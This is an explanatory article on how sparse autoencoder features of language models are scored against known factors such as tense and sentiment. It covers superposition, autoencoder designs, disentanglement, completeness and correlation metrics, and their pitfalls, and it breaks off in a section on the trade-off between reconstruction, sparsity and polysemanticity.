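# Testing sparse autoencoder features of language models against known factors

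## Sparse autoencoders and what counts as a known factor

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Each position in the list is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person could name, such as legal terminology or the past tense, whereas the raw activations mix many such things together. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind to its Gemma 2 models (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

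That hope is difficult to check because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. One workaround is to compare the features with known factors, which are properties whose true value is available for every input. Several scores make this comparison, and they measure different things. Disentanglement is high when each feature helps to predict only one factor, completeness is high when only one feature predicts each factor, and informativeness is high when all the features together predict the factors accurately. The mean correlation coefficient is the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching feature.

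### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, computes an output from the result and adds that output back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

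A single coordinate of this vector need not mean anything. If someone rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, the model would compute the same function, but the coordinates would hold different numbers. So if the stream carries the tense of a sentence, that information may lie along any direction.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up reports that a few coordinates in large models hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a typical layer of their own model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. But when they rotated a model at random, its loss barely changed, and models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the ordinary one. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates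 coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate with extreme values is therefore weak evidence that the model represents one factor there.

### Superposition

Neurons, the units inside a transformer's MLP layers, look more promising. These layers process one token at a time, and the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes those coordinates special. But a neuron can still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated factors. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

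The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. According to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can represent more factors than it has dimensions if it gives each factor a direction almost at right angles to the others. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates is then a sum over $m$ factors, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, g_j$$

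Here $g_j$ is the direction of factor $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most factors on any one token. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a factor present at strength 5 looks like the other factor at strength 0.5. This interference stays small as long as few factors are present at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out faint false readings. In one demonstration, researchers trained a network to compress five artificial factors into two dimensions and recover them. When the factors were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but when they were rare, it stored extra ones at oblique angles.

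The residual stream is a likely place for such packing. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so after 25 layers the neurons that have contributed to the stream outnumber its coordinates by about 100 to 1.

Researchers still dispute the superposition hypothesis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These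 results concern neurons, but many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, where Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition.

A more basic objection is that directions may not correspond to factors at all. A steering vector is added to a model's activations to shift its output. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. The sum above assumes that strength is a matter of degree and that factors combine by addition. These results suggest that both assumptions can fail in ordinary language models, at least for vectors optimised to steer.

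### Encoder, decoder and loss

Training a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to run the sum backwards: given only the vectors $x$, find the directions and the strengths. The encoder computes the code $z$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

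$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the activations and is weighted by $\lambda$.

The number of features is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues worked on 512 MLP neurons and tried sizes from 512 to 131,072. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, or 32 per coordinate. Recovering this many features from a much shorter vector is possible only because few of them are active at once. Older research on disentanglement rarely faced this problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, points out that this research generally assumed no more factors than dimensions.

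Designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. The original ReLU autoencoder uses the L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary by token but still averages $k$. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. The Matryoshka autoencoder that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of eight evaluations, combines the BatchTopK rule with nested dictionaries. The first block of features has to reconstruct the vector alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on.

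### Measuring a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean.

In a small example, the stream has two coordinates and there are three equally common tokens. The dictionary has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the stream vector with each direction, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero.

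| Token | Vector | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Second | (0, 4) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 |
| Third | (−3, −4) | (0, 0, 4) | (−2.4, −3.2) | 1 |

One feature is active on each token, so L0 is 1. The squared errors add up to 3. The mean of the vectors is (0, 0), and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so the explained variance is 1 − 3/50 = 0.94. Every activation is exactly 1 too low. This shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, because with these directions and $\lambda = 2$, no other code has a lower loss.

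Explained variance gives every direction equal weight, whether or not later layers use it. A second measure puts the reconstruction back into the model and looks at its prediction loss, the cross-entropy error on the next token. Karvonen and colleagues define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with zeros in place of the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 8.0, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss.

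None of this involves a factor. Suppose that only the third token in the example comes from a past-tense sentence. The third feature then tracks tense perfectly. If the first token also comes from a past-tense sentence, the first and third features each catch half of the past-tense tokens, and no single feature fires on both. The second feature tracks tense only in reverse, since it fires on the one token that is not from a past-tense sentence. The vectors, the codes, L0 and the figure of 0.94 are the same in both cases, because the loss depends on the vectors alone. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly and explain nothing, since each distinct vector could have its own feature. They treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. The loss sometimes even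 favours features that mix factors.

### Three sources of known factors

Synthetic activations offer the most complete knowledge of the factors, and they involve no language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. To make each artificial vector, they switched each direction on or off at random, with about 20 on at a time, then gave the active ones random strengths and added them up. In one version, all the directions were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, to imitate the long tail that researchers see in practice.

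When the directions are planted, the experimenter knows each one and when it is present, and the data have exactly the form that the superposition hypothesis assumes. If an autoencoder fails under these favourable conditions, there is good reason to doubt that it will work under harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because it carries over to a language model only to the extent that the model's activations are sparse sums of directions. Success also needs a careful definition. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a decoder direction can match a planted one almost perfectly while the feature never fires when the factor is present.

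Sentences generated from a grammar can be run through a real language model, and their labels are exact. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by random choices, and generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and so test whether an autoencoder confuses factors that tend to coincide. If two factors always coincide, no method can tell them apart without further assumptions.

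The grammar does not establish where, or whether, the model represents a factor. A sentence may be in the past tense even if the model has no direction for tense. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations. Each probe was accurate on its own factor value and at chance on the others, which supports the assumption that the model represents these factors linearly. However, four factors are very few, and a feature that responds to only one of them may also respond to a property that nobody labelled.

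Natural text is the closest to what language models process in use. Labels exist for attributes such as a passage's sentiment, a person's profession and gender, or the country a city is in. One test in *SAEBench* picks the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without an attribute, then trains a probe on those features alone. With $k = 1$, high accuracy means that a single feature is nearly enough to detect the attribute in real text.

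Using natural text means giving up control over which attributes occur together, so a feature may score well on profession by responding to gender. A low score is also ambiguous, because the autoencoder may have lost the attribute or the model may never have represented it in a form that matches the labels. A probe on the original activations can help separate these explanations, but it cannot show which factors the model uses.

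### Detecting a factor and changing it

A feature detects a factor if its activation depends on whether the factor is present in the input. Researchers can test this with labeled inputs alone. They need an intervention to test the separate question of whether the feature changes the factor in the output. They alter the feature's activation, decode the altered code, put the resulting vector back into the residual stream and observe what the model produces.

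In RAVEL, one of the evaluations in *SAEBench*, the experimenter copies selected feature activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The RAVEL disentanglement score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged, so it differs from the disentanglement score based on prediction.

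Bricken and colleagues list both properties among the requirements for a useful decomposition, and note that training does not use a feature's downstream effects. Those effects can therefore serve as an independent check on what the feature seems to mean, but training does nothing to make the two agree. The encoder can pick up any pattern that accompanies a factor, while the effect on the output depends on how later layers respond to the decoder direction. Mueller and colleagues found that most features were sensitive to only one of the four factors, yet steering the top feature for a factor often changed several.

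## How disentanglement and informativeness are scored, and when the scores mislead

To compute most scores that compare features with known factors, a researcher runs a language model on labelled sentences, records the feature activations, and trains predictors of the labels on those activations. The scores summarise how accurate the predictors are and which features they depend on, so they measure only how well the features detect the factors.

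The procedure comes from research on images. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They tried the scores on 200,000 computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) added scores for explicitness and size in *DCI-ES*.

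### The importance matrix

Suppose there are $M$ features and $K$ factors. The researcher trains one predictor per factor, giving each predictor all $M$ features as input, and then works out how much each predictor relies on each feature. The results form an $M \times K$ matrix $R$, where $R_{ij}$ is the importance of feature $i$ for predicting factor $j$. In DCI-ES, the importances are nonnegative and each column sums to 1.

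How a feature's importance is measured depends on the predictor, and Eastwood and Williams used two types. Lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights. Once all features and factors are scaled to the same variance, a feature's importance is the absolute value of its weight. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees, and a feature's importance reflects how often the trees split the data on it.

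The choice of regressor can change the disentanglement score, D, considerably. For one image model, a variational autoencoder, D was 0.67 with lasso and 0.86 with a random forest. Eastwood and colleagues also computed D for the raw pixels of photographs of a robot arm, and got 0.84 with a random forest but 0.22 with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. Single pixels are hardly a disentangled description of a scene, so the higher score is probably due more to the random forest than to the pixels.

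The same code can get different completeness scores from lasso and a random forest if it contains redundant features. When two features always fire together, lasso may put all the weight on one of them, whereas a random forest tends to divide the importance between them.

### Disentanglement and completeness

Disentanglement describes the rows of the matrix. Dividing a row by its sum turns it into a probability distribution $P_i$ over the factors. The score for feature $i$ is 1 minus the entropy of that distribution, which measures how even it is:

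$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

Because the logarithm has base $K$, $D_i$ is 1 for a feature that matters for only one factor and 0 for a feature that matters equally for all factors. The overall $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each feature's total importance, so a feature that predicts nothing doesn't affect it.

Completeness describes the columns. If each column adds up to 1, the score for factor $j$ is

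$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} R_{ij}\log_M R_{ij}$$

The completeness score for a factor is 1 if its predictor depends on a single feature and 0 if it depends equally on all $M$ features. The overall C is the unweighted average over the factors.

Take a dictionary of four features and two factors, tense and sentiment:

| Feature | Importance for tense | Importance for sentiment | $D_i$ | Weight in D |
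|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |

Only feature 3 mixes the two factors, and it has little weight, so D is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.90. Completeness, C, depends on the entropy of each factor's column, which is 1.36 bits for tense and 0.47 bits for sentiment, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four features. C is therefore 1 − 1.36/2 = 0.32 for tense and 1 − 0.47/2 = 0.77 for sentiment, with an average of 0.54. Feature splitting produces this pattern of high D with low C. Nearly every feature is specific to one factor, but predicting tense takes several features.

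A low C is not always a defect. One of the teapot's viewing angles covers a full circle, and a single number cannot represent a circle without a jump. Some of the image models represented this angle with at least two variables, which resembled its sine and cosine, and this lowers C.

### Completeness depends on dictionary size

Adding features that never fire, until the dictionary has 16,384 features, raises C without improving the representation of either factor. The predictors can work exactly as before, leaving the entropies at 1.36 bits for tense and 0.47 bits for sentiment. But the maximum entropy is now 14 bits instead of 2, so C becomes 1 − 1.36/14 = 0.90 for tense and 0.97 for sentiment. In a dictionary of this size, even a factor that depends equally on 128 features has a C of 0.5.

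D stays at 0.90 because silent features have no weight. But D does depend on the number of factors in the list. A feature that matters equally for two factors has a $D_i$ of 0 if the list contains only those two, 0.5 if it contains four and 0.85 if it contains a hundred.

The problem with C is general, because the usual definition uses the code's size as the base of the logarithm. This is the definition in Eastwood and Williams and in Eastwood and colleagues, which both give every factor equal weight in the average. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) uses the same base but rewrites D and C as conditional entropies, which weights each factor by the total importance in its column. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) also weights C this way. The two averages are equal when every column sums to 1.

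Mueller and colleagues applied DCI-ES to language models, but the formula in their main text omits the base of the logarithm and the rescaling of the rows. With base 2 and no rescaling, it would give feature 1 in the example a $D_i$ of 0.5, even though that feature predicts only tense. Their scores presumably follow the standard definition, since their appendix includes the rescaling and they built on the code of Eastwood and colleagues.

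Values of C therefore can't be compared between dictionaries of different sizes. A simple alternative is to raise 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, which gives an effective number of features. In the example, this number is 2.6 for tense and 1.4 for sentiment, whether or not the silent features are counted.

### Informativeness and explained variance

Papers score informativeness on different scales. Eastwood and Williams report the prediction error, so lower is better. Eastwood and colleagues subtract the error from 1. Mueller and colleagues use the share of correct predictions. On that scale, a code with no information about tense still scores about 0.5 if half the sentences are in the past tense, so a score of 0.6 can be only slightly better than guessing.

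The type of predictor can also reverse a ranking here. Among the teapot models, InfoGAN had the lowest error with lasso, at 0.23 against 0.37 for the variational autoencoder. With a random forest, InfoGAN's error was 0.13 and the variational autoencoder's was 0.09. The variational autoencoder contained more information about the factors, but in a form that a linear predictor could not extract.

Informativeness also differs from explained variance. Suppose tense accounts for 1% of the variance of the activations. An autoencoder could lose all information about tense, reconstruct everything else and still explain 99% of the variance, but predicting tense from its features would be no better than chance.

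The informativeness score I can also be high when an autoencoder explains less of the variance. On Gemma-2-2B, the TopK autoencoder of Mueller and colleagues explained 78% of the variance and their ReLU autoencoder 98.7%, yet I was high for both. The 22% that the TopK autoencoder missed evidently held little that a predictor needed for these four factors. But about half of the ReLU features were active on a typical input, against fewer than 1% of the TopK features, so the comparison does not show which design is better.

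### Explicitness

A factor may be present in a code but hard to extract. Eastwood and colleagues measure this by training predictors of increasing capacity, such as random forests with deeper trees or neural networks with wider layers. They plot the loss on held-out data against capacity, which gives a loss-capacity curve. Let $A_j$ be the area between the curve for factor $j$ and a horizontal line at its lowest point, counted up to the capacity at which the curve reaches that point. Then

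$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^{b}-\ell^{*})}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^{b}$ is the loss of a baseline such as always guessing the mean, and $\ell^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss.

For example, let the capacities be 0, 1 and 2, the baseline loss 1 and the lowest possible loss 0. If a code gives losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the denominator is 1, so E is 0.8. A code with a loss of 0.1 at every capacity has an E of 1, because extra capacity doesn't reduce the loss. A code that contains nothing about the factor also has an E of 1, because its loss is 1 at every capacity, so E is meaningful only alongside I.

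A code can score high on explicitness and low on disentanglement. Eastwood and colleagues linearly mixed the true factors of the robot-arm images so that every code variable contained some of each factor. With multilayer perceptrons as predictors, informativeness and explicitness were both 1.0, while disentanglement was 0.13. The perceptrons can easily undo a linear mixture, but no single variable represents one factor. Explicitness fell to 0.72 with random forests, which have more trouble with mixtures because they split on one variable at a time.

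For some purposes, E is more useful than D or C. Across 30 image representations and 14 prediction tasks, E had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors, while the correlations for D and C were much weaker. However, the tasks were simple functions of the factors, which favours E. D and C matter more for reading or adjusting individual features.

Longer codes also tend to score better on I and E. When Eastwood and colleagues increased the size of an ordinary autoencoder's code from 10 variables to 500, E rose from 0.72 to 0.93, partly because a linear predictor has more parameters when it has more inputs. They therefore report size as a fifth score, $K/M$. For four factors and 16,384 features, $K/M$ is about 0.0002, and a value this low means that a sparse autoencoder has a large advantage on I and E over any compact code.

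### What perfect scores would establish

A code identifies the factors if it recovers them up to some permitted change, such as a different order. Eastwood and colleagues link combinations of perfect scores to three forms of identifiability:

| Scores equal to 1 | Permitted changes | Example of a code for factors $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | order and sign | $(-b,\ a)$ |
| D, C and I | order, and an invertible function of each factor | $(b^3,\ a)$ |
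| I and E | any invertible linear mixture | $(a+b,\ a-b)$ |

The code in the last row keeps all the information, but neither of its variables corresponds to a factor. High I and E alone therefore don't show whether single features correspond to factors.

These results require the simplest predictor to be linear and the importance of a feature to be zero exactly when the predictor does not depend on it. The proofs for the first two rows also assume that the code has as many variables as factors, but a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features and researchers label a handful of factors. Perfect D and C would still match each factor with its own feature, but they would not show that the feature depends on that factor alone.

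Suppose feature 1 in the earlier example fires on past-tense sentences and also on legal text, but nobody has labelled legal text. Its row is still (0.5, 0) and its $D_i$ is still 1. If a researcher adds legal text to the list and feature 1 turns out to have an importance of 0.5 for it, $D_i$ drops to 0.37. A high D therefore shows that the features separate the listed factors from one another, not that they are monosemantic.

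Sometimes no method could score well on disentanglement (D). Eastwood and Williams point out that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose distribution looks the same in every direction, the factors can be recovered only up to a rotation. The informativeness score (I) is still valid then, but D and the completeness score (C) depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The distribution of independent sparse factors does not look the same in every direction, which is one reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to find the right axes.

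### Mean correlation coefficient

MCC needs no predictors, only correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \left|\mathrm{corr}\!\left(z_{\pi(j)},\, y_j\right)\right|$$

Here $y_j$ is the value of factor $j$ and $z_{\pi(j)}$ is the activation of its matching feature. MCC is a popular measure. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on two related fields, causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ (the share of a factor's variance that a predictor explains) and two used DCI.

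The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) has at least two versions. Joshi and colleagues use the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, so no feature can serve two factors. Mueller and colleagues choose the best feature for each factor separately, so the same feature can appear twice. They choose features on training sentences and compute the correlations on test sentences. A factor with several values is split into yes-or-no factors (four for domain), and their correlations are averaged before the overall mean is taken. Some studies with planted factors use "MCC" for a different measurement, which compares decoder directions with planted directions.

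Feature splitting lowers MCC sharply. Suppose that half of all inputs contain a factor, and that $k$ features divide these inputs equally, each firing at a constant strength on its own share. The correlation between the factor and any one feature is $1/\sqrt{2k-1}$. That is 0.58 for two features and 0.23 for ten, even though the features together predict the factor perfectly. A low MCC may therefore mean that the factor is missing or only that it is split, and the informativeness score can distinguish these cases.

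### k-sparse probes

*SAEBench* includes a k-sparse probe, which is trained on only $k$ selected features. Repeating the test with larger $k$ shows how concentrated a factor is. If accuracy keeps rising up to $k = 10$, the factor is spread across several features. Unlike C, the result does not change when the dictionary gains silent features.

The score depends on how the researcher selects the $k$ features. Mueller and colleagues compared two methods. The *SAEBench* rule selects features by the difference in their average activation. The other method trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Logistic regression worked better for small $k$, and the *SAEBench* rule generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten features. The *SAEBench* rule probably does worse at small $k$ because it judges each feature separately and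 may select several that carry the same information. With most of their autoencoders, performance levelled off at around ten features, but the ReLU autoencoder was still improving at 50.

A k-sparse probe measures aspects of informativeness and completeness, but not disentanglement. For example, a feature that detects tense well may also respond to sentiment, and a probe for tense would not show this.

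### Tests on codes built by hand

A trained autoencoder can get a low score because it was trained poorly or because the metric is flawed. To test the metrics alone, Joshi and colleagues trained no autoencoder. They drew the factors at random and calculated codes from them with fixed formulas, so any wrong score came from the metric. One code contained each factor in rescaled form and should have scored perfectly. Another multiplied the factors by a matrix, so that every code variable was a mixture. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. The factors were continuous and most of the codes were dense, so the exact numbers may not carry over to sparse features and yes-or-no labels.

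#### Correlated factors

A simple case from the paper's appendix shows how correlation between factors inflates MCC. Let two code variables be identical, each the sum of the same two factors. If the factors have a correlation of $\rho$, each variable correlates with each factor at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For independent factors this is 0.71. For $\rho = 0.9$ it is 0.97, although the code is the same and still cannot separate the factors. This matters for natural text, where attributes often occur together. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on sentences in which the factors are independent, even when they were correlated in training.

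D had the opposite problem. It was close to zero for almost any linear mixture, even those that kept all the information. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative, which is fair only if the aim was to recover the factors up to a linear mixture, because D is meant to be low for mixed codes. The real difficulty is that a low D does not distinguish a mixture from a code unrelated to the factors, so a researcher needs I to tell them apart.

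D can also fall below 1 for a perfect code if one factor determines another. In one test, the second factor was the cube of the first. A nonlinear predictor could then use either variable for either factor, which spread the importance over both and lowered D. With a linear predictor, the same code can score a perfect D. City and country labels have a similar relationship, since the city determines the country.

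#### Dropped factors

In this test, the code contains perfect copies of some factors and nothing about the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when only one of ten factors remained, because the one-to-one version averages only over matched pairs. Mueller and colleagues use a version that averages over every factor, so a missing factor would lower the score. $R^2$, which measures informativeness, fell in proportion to the number of missing independent factors.

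The paper contradicts itself about D. The caption of its summary figure gives a perfect D with nine of ten factors gone, and a proposition in the appendix states that D and C approach 1 as the sample grows. But the caption of the plot for this experiment describes D as declining steadily as independent factors disappear, and two later captions report the same trend.

The same code can get the best possible disentanglement score (D = 1) or the worst (D = 0), probably depending on how the importance matrix is scaled. Suppose a code has one variable, which captures one of ten factors. If the raw importances for the nine missing factors are close to zero, as the proof in the appendix assumes, the variable's row has a single large entry and D is 1. If the researcher rescales every column to add up to 1, as DCI-ES requires, the variable gets an importance of 1 for all ten factors and D is 0. Anyone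 who reports D should state the scaling, and should also report informativeness (I) for each factor to show which ones the code misses.

None of the metrics accounted for factors that can be calculated from two others, as voltage can from current and resistance. Leaving out such a factor loses no information, but the predictors failed to detect the relationship, so $R^2$ and similar scores fell as if the factor had been independent.

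#### More codes than factors

Sparse autoencoders always have far more features than a researcher has labelled factors. For a dense linear mixture of five factors, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though every code in the larger set was still a mixture. Joshi and colleagues do not explain the rise in detail. One plausible reason is that a few of the 50 random mixtures happen to consist mostly of one factor, and the predictors rely on those. Because D weights each code by its importance, the other codes would barely affect the score.

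This result is a serious warning for language models, where 16,384 features and four factors give a ratio of about 4,000. A high D may be partly a product of the size of the dictionary. (The caption of the summary figure describes the test differently, with MCC rising for mixed codes and D falling for unmixed ones, but the caption of the detailed plot confirms the rise in D.)

Splitting again made MCC misleadingly low. When several codes shared the representation of each factor without mixing it with others, D stayed near 1, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. All the metrics were stable only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of existing ones.

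#### Pure noise

The last test used random codes unrelated to the factors, so every score should have been about 0. With half as many codes as samples, MCC was 0.83, because some of the many codes correlate with a factor by chance and MCC keeps the highest correlations. $R^2$ stayed near 0 because it is computed on data not used to fit the predictor.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. Their own analysis supports a different rule. For $M$ codes and $N$ samples, it puts the chance level at roughly

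$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{N}}$$

which grows very slowly with $M$. The values that they print for this formula match 10 codes, so a ratio of one half means only 20 samples. With 16,384 features and 1,007 sentences, there are 16 times as many features as samples, yet the formula gives just 0.14. The formula underestimates the chance level in small samples (it gives 0.48 where the observed score was 0.83), so it is no substitute for a direct test. Still, the number of samples matters much more than the ratio.

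### Controls for a sound evaluation

A score should be compared with the score of a reference code of the same size. Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every metric on a random code with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples. For a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary with random weights is another useful baseline, because its features do depend on the input and can carry information about the factors without training. If the trained and random dictionaries both have a D of 0.8, that score is no evidence that training has separated anything. Probes on the original activations provide a reference point at the high end.

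Researchers should select features on one set of data and score them on another. For both MCC and k-sparse probes, this removes most of the inflation in scores that comes from selecting features that match the labels by chance. Where possible, the factors should also vary independently in the test data. This is often impractical with natural text, in which case researchers should report the correlations between the labels alongside the scores.

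An average score can hide a failure on one factor. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained an image model on objects of varying hue and size. Its overall scores were comparable to those of a rival method, but no single variable captured the full circle of hues. Scoring each factor separately revealed this. The best variable's normalised mutual information with hue was 0.67 for the model and 0.89 for its rival, where 1 means that the variable determines hue completely. For language models, the equivalent is to report I, the chance level and the effective number of features separately for each factor, such as tense or sentiment.

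Reported scores must also state the type of predictor, the measure of importance, the scaling of its columns, the base of the logarithm and the version of MCC. In the worked example, silent features alone raised C for tense from 0.32 to 0.90, which is probably a larger difference than most comparisons between autoencoders would produce.

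## Why accurate reconstruction can favour features that mix factors

A sparse autoencoder may score low on known factors because of flawed metrics or poor training, or because features that mix factors have a lower loss than features that separate them. In the last case, better training would make the scores worse.

### What sparsity adds

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the factors behind them. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions turn the factors into new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on all the original factors. The data could have come from the original factors or the new variables, so no method can tell which from the data alone.

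In the simplest case, the rotation problem from the previous section, two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Rotating two independent uniform variables would change their joint distribution, but a nonlinear function can mix them without changing it.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods. The random seed and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

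Learning the factors therefore takes assumptions about both the model and the data. A sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder and few active features, and its users assume that the activations are sums of a few factor directions. Under these assumptions, mixing has a price. Take a token on which one factor has strength 1 and another is absent. A code aligned with the factors has one nonzero entry, while a code rotated by 45 degrees has two, each of size 0.71. The rotation raises the number of active features from 1 to 2 and the sum in the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover such factors, because a variable that is exactly zero on most tokens has no density.)

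A sparsity penalty favours the sparsest code, whose features need not match the factors. If two factors often occur together, representing them with one feature is sparser than using two.

### The trade-off between error, sparsity and mixing

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) built a theory on this observation in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. In their model, activation vectors are again sums of factor directions, but each of the $K$ factors is either absent or present at strength 1.

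The factors may occur together in any pattern. "Rate" in the title is L0, and "distortion" is the mean squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity depends on the angles between the direction $d_i$ of each of the $M$ features and the factor directions $g_j$:

$$P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(1 - \max_j \cos^2(d_i, g_j)\Bigr)$$

A feature that points along one factor contributes 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular factors contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten contributes 0.9. Unlike the disentanglement score D, this measure requires the true directions, so nobody can compute it for a language model.

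Let $L^*(\epsilon, p)$ be the lowest L0 that any autoencoder of a given type can reach with an error of at most $\epsilon$ and a polysemanticity of at most $p$. $L^*$ never falls as $p$ gets smaller, a result called the monotonicity theorem. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from, and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. For the same reason, the lowest error at a given L0 never falls as $p$ gets smaller.

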